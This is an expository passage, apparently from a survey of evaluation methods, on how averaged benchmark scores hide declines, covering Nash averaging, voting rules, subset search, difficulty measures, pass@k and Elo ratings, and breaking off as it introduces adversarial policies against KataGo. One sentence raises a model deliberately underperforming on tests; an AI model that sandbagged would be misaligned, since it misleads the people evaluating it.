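An average also tilts when several tasks, such as opening a top drawer and a bottom drawer, test the same skill. In a suite of 50 or 100 tasks, such duplicates are hard to spot. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a method, Nash averaging, that removes the effect of exact duplicates automatically. It treats the results table as a game between two players, one choosing agents (here, the policies) and one choosing tasks:

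1. Put every policy's score on every task into a table, using a common scale.
2. The chooser of agents spreads weight over the policies, trying to make the weighted average score as high as possible.
3. The chooser of tasks spreads weight over the tasks, trying to make the same average as low as possible.
4. Find a pair of weightings such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. This is a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads the weight most evenly.
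5. Score each policy by its average under the task weights from step 4.

In symbols, let S be the table, with one row i per policy and one column j per task, and let a and w be the weights on policies and tasks. The two players solve

max over a, min over w, of the sum of aᵢ Sᵢⱼ wⱼ

and policy i's Nash average is the sum of Sᵢⱼwⱼ over the tasks.

Suppose policy A stacks cups successfully 90% of the time and opens a drawer 40% of the time, while policy B manages 60% and 70%. If the chooser of tasks puts more than half the weight on cups, the chooser of agents can score above 65% by picking A, and if less than half, by picking B. The chooser of tasks therefore settles on half, and both policies get a Nash average of 65%.

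Listing the drawer task twice changes the plain averages to 56.7% for A and 66.7% for B, so B looks ten points better. Nash averaging splits the drawer task's weight of one half equally between the two copies, so both policies stay at 65%. Adding an easy task on which both policies score 95% also makes no difference, because the chooser of tasks would gain nothing by using it. The method also works for agents that play each other, including when their results are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors.

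Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, a standard test at the time. The agents included several well-known learning systems, a human player, and a program that pressed buttons at random. The researchers rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1 and found that the human tied for first place with the best learning systems. They concluded that the systems had seemed better than humans only because the collection contained too many games that suited the systems.

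This result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns the systems of 2018. It was also weaker than it sounds, because all agents given any weight by the player choosing agents must tie for first place. Otherwise, that player would move the weight to the better ones. The tie therefore showed that the human was still among the best choices against the hardest mix of games, but not that the human and the machines were equally good at Atari in general.

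### Too few tasks, and voting as an alternative

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) object that Nash averaging may base the whole ranking on just a few tasks, however many the testers ran. The method weights tasks to make scores as low as possible, so tasks that don't help lower them get no weight.

In the cup and drawer example, a small change in B's results can greatly change A's Nash average. If B's success rate at stacking cups rises from 60% to 69%, the weight on cups rises to 59%, and the two policies tie at 69.4%. If it rises another two points, to 71%, the weight on cups drops to zero. B now scores at least 70% on both tasks, so the chooser of agents can rely on B alone, and the chooser of tasks puts all the weight on the drawer, where B is weaker at exactly 70%. A's Nash average falls from 69.4% to 40%, although A has not changed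 and its 90% at cups is still the best result in the table. A two-point difference is well within the error of most robot tests. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump in this way when the data change slightly.

Lanctot and colleagues also object that Nash averaging needs scores that are comparable across tasks, which brings back the problem of choosing a scale. They add that its ranking can depend heavily on which agents are in the table.

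Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter. Each task's vote is a ranking of the agents from best to worst. Only the order counts, so scores such as Atari points and drawers opened don't need a common scale. Of the voting rules they compare, they favour maximal lotteries. For every pair of agents, this rule counts the tasks on which the first does better and subtracts those on which the second does. It then finds a weighting of the agents that no other weighting beats on these margins. An agent that beats every other agent head to head gets all the weight. To get a full ranking, they remove the winner or winners and repeat the procedure with the rest.

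In the ten-game example, voting favours the old version by nine games to one. This seems right, but voting ignores the size of each change along with the scale of the scores, so the result would be the same if each of the nine scores had fallen only from 1.0 to 0.999.

Voting doesn't solve the problem of redundant tasks either. The rule protects against duplicate agents, but a drawer task that appears twice gets two votes. Lanctot and colleagues accept this deliberately. They argue that if copies made no difference, evaluators couldn't give important tasks more weight, and that people should set those weights themselves. Balduzzi and colleagues list the user's loss of control as a drawback of their own method. Letting people set the weights seems better for anyone with a particular use in mind, because a kitchen owner knows how often the drawer needs opening, and an equilibrium is computed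 without that information. Neither method was designed to find declines, so the developer still has to read the table task by task to find them.

### How often the order changes

The choice of weights in the average can change which policy looks best, because policies often rank differently on different tasks. The clearest count of such changes comes from language models that answer questions rather than policies that act. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks whose 839,000 items are labeled by subject, skill and cultural context. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 32,954 English items. Of the 105 pairs of models, 29.5% swapped order between the Science items and the Art and Sports items.

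Some of these swaps must be noise, because closely matched models can change places by chance. The subject labels are also imperfect, since the language model that assigned them was right 87.1% of the time on a validation set. Even so, similar averages hid larger differences within subjects. Among pairs whose overall accuracy differed by at most 5 percentage points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, while the typical gap within a subject was 4.70 points.

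The models' ranking also depended on how the researchers chose the test questions. They repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and in the proportions of each of two popular benchmarks. A model's accuracy in English varied by 3.39 points on average across the four. When they assembled a test for a legal chatbot, the model that led the balanced test lost first place to a smaller model from the same family.

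Benchmark names are a poor guide to these proportions. BenchHub's labels put 65.1% of the English items outside the subjects their benchmarks advertised. The English version of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, leans towards humanities and social science, while 76.1% of its Korean counterpart is science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that scores lower in Korean may therefore be worse at Korean or worse at mathematics, and the two overall scores are not enough to tell which.

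### Subsets without labels

All these splits need someone to name the groups first. A decline can also occur in a group that nobody has labelled, such as photographs taken in poor light. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method that searches for such groups. The paper studies image and text classifiers, which make one decision per item rather than acting in an environment, but the problem is the same.

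Researchers often train many models on data from one source, such as one group of hospitals, and test them both on new data from that source (in-distribution) and on data from a different one (out-of-distribution). Models that do better on the first test usually do better on the second. When that holds, as *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) notes, a developer can choose the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy. OODSelect looks for parts of the out-of-distribution data on which choosing this way fails.

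The search begins with a table that records whether each model classified each out-of-distribution item correctly. The researchers choose a subset size, say 1,000 items, and an optimizer looks for the items that minimize the correlation between the models' in-distribution accuracy and their accuracy on the subset. Trying every combination would take far too long, so the optimizer gives each item a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights gradually, with a penalty if their total strays from the chosen size.

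The largest effect was in chest X-rays. The researchers trained 1,800 models to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system absent from the training data. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over all these images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 (77%).

A correlation can be negative in three quarters of the data and strongly positive overall because correlation ignores how large the differences are. Suppose that, from the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy falls by 2 points on 77% of the images and rises by 30 points on the other 23%. Overall accuracy then rises by about 5 points, because the large gain on the smaller part outweighs the slight loss on the larger part, just as one game outweighed nine in the Atari-style average.

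The optimizer selects items to produce a negative correlation, so finding one is not surprising in itself. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore chose the items using one set of models and measured the correlation on others. They also compared the result with random subsets of the same size, where the correlation stayed strongly positive. For the items that models most often got wrong, they found only a weak correlation, which suggests that the selected subsets are not just collections of difficult or mislabelled images. These checks make it unlikely that the result is a fluke of particular models, but they don't show that the pattern would hold for new images.

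It is also hard to say what the selected items have in common. In one wildlife collection, the subset contained more partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs. In the X-rays, conditions of the lung lining appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images, a difference far too small for a hospital to identify which patients are at risk. Such a subset may not exist, and its size varied widely between datasets. In a set of object sketches, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained only 6% of the images.

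Descriptions of the finding differ in strength. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The correlations support a weaker claim. At a correlation of −0.3, models that do better on average tend to do slightly worse on the subset, but the best model need not be near the bottom. The preprint calls the positive overall correlation "often" an artifact of aggregation, while in the published abstract Salaudeen and colleagues write only that it "can be" one.

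The method needs correct answers for the new data and results from hundreds or thousands of models, which few developers of robot policies have. A laboratory that has kept many policies from its training runs and tested them all from the same starting positions could try a smaller version. If the selected positions seemed to share a feature, such as a cup near the edge of the table, the laboratory would need to run new trials with cups near the edge to check whether the decline persisted.

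## Splitting results by difficulty

Difficulty levels have an order, which maps and tasks usually lack, so a policy should succeed more often on easier trials. Splitting results by difficulty can reveal an order inversion, where the policy does worse on easier trials than on harder ones, as well as a masked decline at one level. Both findings are reliable only if difficulty is measured well.

### Four measures of difficulty

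The simplest measure of difficulty is a setting of the environment, such as the number of blocks a robot has to stack. The policy can't affect this setting, but it may not match how hard the task is, since two tiny blocks can be harder to stack than five large ones.

Mathematicians have worked out the best possible play for a few games, so testers can measure a position's difficulty by how little room for error it leaves. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) uses one such game, in which an attacker and a defender play on a board with levels from 0 to K. On each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets, the defender destroys one set, and the pieces in the other move up a level. The attacker wins if any piece reaches level K, and the defender wins by destroying all the pieces.

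If the defender chose at random, a piece at level i would reach the top with probability 1/2^(K−i), because it would have to survive K−i turns at even odds. Adding up these probabilities gives the potential of the position:

φ = sum of nᵢ/2^(K−i)

Here nᵢ is the number of pieces at level i. If φ is below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the set with the higher potential. The remaining set has at most half the total, and moving up a level doubles its potential, so the total stays below 1. A single piece on level K would have a potential of 1, so no piece ever gets there. If φ is 1 or more, the attacker can always win. A starting potential just below 1 therefore leaves the defender almost no room for error, and a larger K makes the game longer.

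Knowing the best move also lets a tester grade every move. Raghu and colleagues trained one defender by reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for good outcomes, and another to copy the best move in each position. The copying defender chose the best move more often but won less often. It made more fatal mistakes, which turn a winning position into a losing one, but its average accuracy per move did not reveal them.

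In the same game, defenders did significantly worse against a weaker attacker than against a perfect one. Raghu and colleagues trained the defenders at a potential of 0.95 against a perfect attacker, which splits the pieces as evenly as it can. They then tested the defenders against a weaker attacker, which puts only 10% to 40% of the potential in the smaller set.

For most tasks nobody knows the best play, so testers often measure difficulty by how long a task takes people or how many of them succeed. This puts very different tasks on one scale, but the tasks that are hard for people can differ from those that are hard for machines. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples of tasks where the time people need is a poor guide to the difficulty for AI.

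The remaining approach estimates difficulty from the results of many models. Item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, uses the formula

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a particular model succeeds at a particular task. The model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, b, are measured on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply P changes with the gap between them. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. With a = 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the task's difficulty and 27% of the time if it is one unit below. With a = 2, the figures are 88% and 12%.

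Fitting starts from a table of which models succeeded at which tasks and estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain it. The scale has no natural zero, since adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves the predicted probabilities of success unchanged.

If every task has the same a, the formula ranks the tasks in the same order of difficulty for every model. An order inversion then appears only as a mismatch between the formula and the results, so testers should sort the tasks by b and then check the raw success rates. If a varies, even the formula can give a weak model a better chance at a "harder" task. For example, a model with θ = −1 has a 12% chance at a task with b = 0 and a = 2, but a 32% chance at one with b = 0.5 and a = 0.5.

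### Why the labels need separate data

Estimating difficulty from the same results that are being split can produce false declines. Suppose two versions of a policy are equally good, and each has a 60% chance of solving any of 200 tasks. The tester runs the old version once per task, labels the 120 tasks it solved "easy" and the 80 it failed "hard", and then runs the new version. The new version solves about 72 of the easy tasks and 48 of the hard ones, so success seems to have fallen from 100% to 60% on easy tasks and risen from 0% to 60% on hard ones.

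Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The labels partly reflected the old version's good and bad luck, which didn't carry over to the new version. Labelling tasks by the new version's results would create the opposite illusion.

Testers can avoid the problem by taking the labels from other models' results or from separate runs excluded from the comparison. In an item-response analysis, this means estimating b without the policies under test, especially when the table contains only a few models.

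### Five specialists with nearly the same average

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, into five levels of difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, assigned the levels using a written scale that runs from applying a basic rule (level 1) to reasoning from axioms (level 5). The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, one on each level.

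The table shows the share of problems each copy solved in one attempt. The last row, calculated from the others, shows how far each level's specialist leads the mean of the other four.

| Model | Score on level 1 | Score on level 2 | Score on level 3 | Score on level 4 | Score on level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 specialist | 97.0% | 90.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 52.0% | 78.6% |
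| Level-2 specialist | 94.0% | 91.5% | 82.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 79.6% |
| Level-3 specialist | 95.5% | 91.0% | 83.5% | 72.5% | 56.5% | 79.8% |
| Level-4 specialist | 93.5% | 88.5% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |
| Level-5 specialist | 94.5% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 73.0% | 64.0% | 80.1% |
| Original model | 95.5% | 87.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% | 52.0% | 77.1% |
| Specialist's lead (points) | 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 9.1 | |

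(The paper prints 77.6% as the original model's average, but its five scores average 77.1%.)

The specialists' averages differ by at most 1.5 points, but their scores on level 5 differ by up to 12. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Its specialists averaged between 71.5% and 72.5%, and the specialist's lead was 1.5 points at level 1 and 4.9 at level 5.

Some of the averages also hide declines. The smaller model's level-3 specialist scored 1.7 points higher than the original overall but 3.5 points lower on level 5. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which fits a test of 200 problems per level, so the drop could easily be chance.

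The widening lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chen and colleagues scored every model on the training problems, and each specialist had trained on the ones where it led. Hard problems also leave more room for improvement. As a share of the other models' failures, the lead doesn't widen with difficulty. At level 5, the other four models failed 45% of the problems, and the specialist failed about a fifth fewer. It failed 14% to 22% fewer at levels 2 to 4, and nearly 50% fewer at level 1.

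In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues found that training on hard levels gave the best average, which seems to conflict with the five nearly equal averages in the first. This time they used a separate test set with the same number of problems from each level. Models trained on levels 1 to 3 averaged 78% to 79%, and those trained on levels 4 and 5 averaged 81.0% and 81.5%. The smaller model's average rose from 72.0% after training on level 1 to 78.5% after training on level 5.

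The two findings can be reconciled because they come from different problems and different saved copies of the models. In the second experiment, the researchers kept the copy of each model that did best across all five levels, which they had not done in the first. A model trained on hard problems may do well across all levels at one point in its training and on a narrower range at another. But the researchers chose the copies using the same test they scored them on, which inflates the results. The test also seems to have had only 40 problems per level, judging by the scores, so the larger model's 2.5-point advantage from training on level 5 instead of level 1 amounts to five problems out of 200. The smaller model's 6.5-point advantage is more persuasive.

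On this separate test, the level-5 specialist lost most of its lead on level 5. It solved 52.5% of those problems, while the other four averaged 50.6%, and the level-4 specialist beat it with 55.0%. Much of the original 9-point lead probably came from practice on the same problems, though the change of saved copy may also have contributed.

### One attempt against many

Reinforcement learning can also raise a language model's average while making it worse at problems it could previously solve only now and then. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. To estimate pass@k, they made n attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that k attempts picked at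 random from the n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), averaged over the problems

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B before reinforcement learning (the base model) with the same model after 450 training steps on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

| Test | One attempt, base | One attempt, trained | 256 attempts, base | 256 attempts, trained |
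|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, training problems | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, other problems | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500 | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The losses grew with training. After 150 steps of training, the model was less than a point behind the base model on both Omni-MATH sets at 256 attempts, and a point ahead on MATH500. The reversal also occurred in programming and visual reasoning. The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the same happens in much larger ones.

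Problems that the base model rarely solves cause the reversal. In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, the base model has a 30% chance of solving each of 60 problems on a single attempt, a 2% chance on each of another 10, and no chance on the other 30. Training raises the success rate on the 60 to 80% but lowers it on the 10 to zero. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 18.2% and the trained model 48%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves each of the 10 at least once, so it scores 69.9% and the trained model 60%. Those 10 problems add only 0.2 points to the base model's score with one attempt, but 9.9 points with 256.

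Real results show the same pattern. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In one part of a programming benchmark, the trained model solved one new problem but missed four that the base model had solved.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that problems a model rarely solves contribute little to its training. A common training method samples a group of answers to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem in their comparison of training methods. With eight answers, a problem with a 2% success rate yields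 no correct answer 85% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses fall mainly on these problems, because training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it finds the rare right one.

A model with 256 attempts has many chances to guess the answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The reversal in programming is also unlikely to come from guessing, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

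Other researchers dispute the broader conclusion that reinforcement learning can't teach a model to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the overall score hid the gains. Some of this change must be chance, because the group was defined by the base model's failures. A problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of being solved in a second batch of 256 even without training. The paper analyzes this sampling noise.

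Cai and colleagues raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But their method also trains the model on a few worked solutions from a teacher model. Their result is therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that learning from a stronger model's solutions expands the range of problems a model can solve.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning improved results with 128 attempts per problem only when earlier training had not heavily covered the task and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), however, argues that every gain in single-attempt results is accompanied by worse results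 when the model has many attempts.

A tight limit on answer length can create or hide a reversal, according to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), because base models tend to write longer or less disciplined answers and so have more of them cut off. A fair test gives both models the same problems and enough space to finish.

How much the reversal matters depends on how the model is used. Someone who takes the model's first answer is better off with the trained model, but someone who can check hundreds of answers automatically, as with code that has good tests, may prefer the base model.

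### Time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit, measures an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time. It estimates a horizon of around 110 minutes for the best models of early 2025.

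METR times skilled people on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give its formula as

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's success rate on tasks that take people time t, and α and β are fitted parameters, with β > 0. This is the item-response formula with log₂(t) as the difficulty b, β as the discrimination a, and α/β as the ability θ. The 50% horizon is the time t at which log₂(t) = α/β.

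Suppose an agent has α = 6 and β = 1, with t in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The curve gives a success rate of 88% at 16 minutes, 73% at 32 minutes and 27% at 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

A longer horizon can hide a decline on short tasks. If an update changes α to 3.5 and β to 0.5, the agent's 50% horizon doubles to 128 minutes, but its success rate on 4-minute tasks falls from 98% to 92%.

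The curve can't show an order inversion, because a positive β makes predicted success fall as tasks get longer. If an agent completed 50% of its 5-minute tasks and 70% of its 30-minute tasks, the fitted curve would still slope down between them.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve can flatten but can't show difficulty falling as tasks get longer, so if some longer tasks were easier for AI than shorter ones, the curve would at most show a flat stretch. Detecting such a reversal requires the raw success rates for bands of task length, which Nguyen and Fithian plot beside their fitted curves.

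In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 analysis also uses 228 tasks, the longest of which take about 30 hours, and METR's chart still ends with Claude Mythos. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) leaves horizons above 16 hours out of the trend, following METR's rule.

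With one run at each of five tasks, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 22 points. Repeating the runs reduces this error less than it would if the runs were independent, because an agent tends to get the same result on a task each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect from independent runs.

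### Explaining an order inversion

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. On Chen and colleagues' separate test, the original 7-billion-parameter model scored 82.5% on level 3 and 77.5% on level 4. If those were its true success rates, the model would score higher on level 4 about a quarter of the time in another test with 40 problems per level. A tester who finds an inversion should run fresh trials at those two levels, using new tasks where possible, since repeated runs of the same task tend to give the same result.

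If the inversion persists, the difficulty labels may be wrong. A robot task with one cup may be labeled easier than a task with three, even though the single cup is transparent and the camera can barely detect it. Running other policies on the same trials can test this. If they also do worse on the "easy" trials, the labels are probably wrong. The other policies should be trained on different data, because policies with the same gap in their training may share a weakness. A second measure of difficulty, such as human success rates, can help distinguish wrong labels from a shared weakness.

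The inversion in the attacker-defender game likely comes from a lack of easy cases in training. Wrong labels can't explain it, because theory shows which attacker is weaker. If the potential is 0.95 and the attacker splits it evenly, it stays at 0.95 whichever set the defender destroys. If the split is 30% to 70%, the potential falls to 0.57 when the defender destroys the larger set, but rises to 1.33, a losing position, when it destroys the smaller one. A defender trained only against even splits has had little practice at telling a large set from a small one. Raghu and colleagues found that some defenders even rated a set containing one piece below an empty set. Defenders trained on tall boards also did worse on shorter ones, and the drop grew with the difference in height.

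The direct check is to add the missing cases to training and see whether the inversion disappears. Broader practice may be enough to remove it. Defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning did noticeably better against the weaker attacker, although they had never met its strategy. Testers should also try earlier saved copies of the policy, because later training can overwrite skills. When Raghu and colleagues trained defenders on a short board and then on a taller one, the second stage sometimes badly damaged the skills learned in the first.

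If retraining is impractical, the tester can compare easy tasks that resemble the training data with easy tasks that don't. An inversion that appears only on the unfamiliar easy tasks would point to a gap in training. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 similar problems and tested it on sets of problems increasingly different from those. It gained 7.25 points on the most similar set and lost 2.5 on the least similar, though each set had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to two problems.

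Language models that write out their reasoning may fail easy items by reasoning for so long that they abandon a correct answer or reach the length limit before answering. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Shojaee and colleagues suggesting that reasoning models beat base models on complex tasks but not on simple ones. This suggests that extra reasoning may not help with easy items, though it isn't an order inversion, because it compares two models on the same tasks.

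Running the same easy items with a lower and a higher limit on reasoning tests this explanation. If success rises under the lower limit, the model was reasoning too much. If it rises under the higher limit, the old limit was cutting answers off. Sorting existing answers by length won't settle the question, because models may also write more when an item is hard for them. None of these checks can rule out that a model is underperforming deliberately.

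## Splitting results by opponent

A policy can beat every highly rated opponent and still lose to a low-rated one with an unusual style. To find such an opponent, a tester needs separate results for each one. Researchers usually collect these in a table with a row and a column for every agent, where each cell holds the row agent's win rate against the column agent. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten agents to 4,950 for a hundred, so game ladders usually condense the table into one rating per player.

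### What Elo ratings leave out

The best-known rating system is Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. It predicts a result from the difference between two ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the two players' ratings. Equal ratings give each player a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed number, often 16 or 32, times the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted chance of winning. If the fixed number is 32, a player who had a 76% chance gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing.

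Balduzzi and colleagues show that if every pair plays equally often, Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted average win rate equals its real one. The ratings therefore depend only on these averages, so two tables with very different win rates for individual pairs can produce the same ratings.

In a hypothetical example, agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Researchers call such results non-transitive. Each agent wins 50% of its games on average, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate in every matchup, which is wrong by 40 percentage points.

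With nine more copies of B, A faces ten opponents that it beats 90% of the time and one, C, that it beats 10% of the time. Its average win rate rises from 50% to (10 × 90 + 10)/11 = 82.7%, though A has not changed. Its Elo rating settles about 257 points above the Bs and 515 above C. The gap with C implies that A has a 95% chance of beating it, but C still wins 90% of their games.

The extra copies also make a decline easier to miss. If an update raised A's win rate against B from 90% to 92% but lowered its win rate against C from 10% to zero, its average would rise to 83.6%, and its rating would rise too. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that inflated ratings can skew training methods that select agents by Elo.

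Many leaderboards for language models use the same formula, under the name Bradley–Terry, to turn people's votes into scores. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* that votes can form a cycle even if every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Ma and colleagues propose applying a version of maximal lotteries, the voting rule that Lanctot and colleagues favour, to each kind of prompt separately, and counting every model the rule gives any weight as a winner.

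### Transitive and cyclic parts

Balduzzi and colleagues split a table of win rates into a part that ratings can explain and a part that they can't:

1. Convert each win rate p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A 50% win rate becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 10% becomes −2.2.
2. Average each agent's log odds over all agents, counting a zero for the agent against itself. This average is its rating.
3. For each pair, take the difference between the two ratings. This is the transitive part.
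4. Subtract the transitive part from the log odds. The remainder is the cyclic part.

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A and C are evenly matched. The ratings are 0.7 for A, 0 for B and −0.7 for C.

| Match | Win rate | Log odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part | Win rate from ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 68% |
| B against C | 90% | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 68% |
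| C against A | 50% | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 19% |

A is the best agent on average and C the worst, but each agent has an advantage of 1.5 over the next one in the loop. When C plays A, this advantage exactly cancels C's lower rating. Ratings can reproduce a table perfectly only if the log odds around every loop of three agents add up to zero, and here they add up to 4.4. In the earlier example, where each agent won 90% of its games against the next, the transitive part is zero, so the cyclic part makes up the whole table.

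Multidimensional Elo uses both parts. It gives each agent a rating r and at least one extra pair of numbers, x and y, and predicts

log odds that i beats j = rᵢ − rⱼ + (xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ)

Swapping i and j reverses the sign, so the two agents' chances always add up to 100%. For the 90% cycle, equal ratings and the pairs (1.59, 0) for A, (−0.80, 1.38) for B and (−0.80, −1.38) for C reproduce all three results. These pairs are evenly spaced points on a circle, and each agent beats the next one around it. Larger tables may need more than one pair per agent.

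Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on published results for eight Go programs, seven of them variants of AlphaGo. Three of the eight formed a cycle: an AlphaGo variant with a value network (which estimates who is winning), one with a policy network (which suggests moves), and an older program, Zen.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | 70% | 41% | 72% |
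| Policy variant against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value variant | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matches, and multidimensional Elo predicted the right one in all three. Some improvement was to be expected, because multidimensional Elo fits the results with three numbers per program and Elo uses only one.

### Cycles among strong players

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that real-world games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases. On this view, cycles are mainly a problem early in training, and a single rating may be enough for a finished policy.

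Elo can fail even without cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) explain in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo also assumes that log odds add up. Under this assumption, the log odds that player 1 beats player 3 equal the log odds that player 1 beats player 2 plus the log odds that player 2 beats player 3.

Suppose that, of three players, player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. There is no cycle, and player 1 is the best head to head. But Elo assumes that log odds add up, which would require player 1 to beat player 3 96% of the time. Player 2 has the higher average win rate, 70% against 55%, because it beats player 3 so often. Elo therefore rates player 2 about 77 points above player 1 and gives player 1 only a 39% chance in a match that it wins 55% of the time. Player 2 is still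 the better choice for a developer who wants the most wins against this pool, but one who expects the two to meet needs the win rate for that match.

Bertrand and colleagues give each player two numbers, u and v, and predict log odds of uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ. When the results contain no cycle, every v can be positive, and the formula can be rewritten as

log odds that i beats j = vᵢvⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where s = u/v

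Here s ranks the players, and v controls how strongly a difference in rank affects the result. Giving player 1 the highest s and player 2 a much larger v reproduces all three win rates. Bertrand and colleagues report that this method predicts new match-ups better than Elo does in several real games, including chess and StarCraft II.

### A beginner-level program that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for cycles involving KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

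They froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it:

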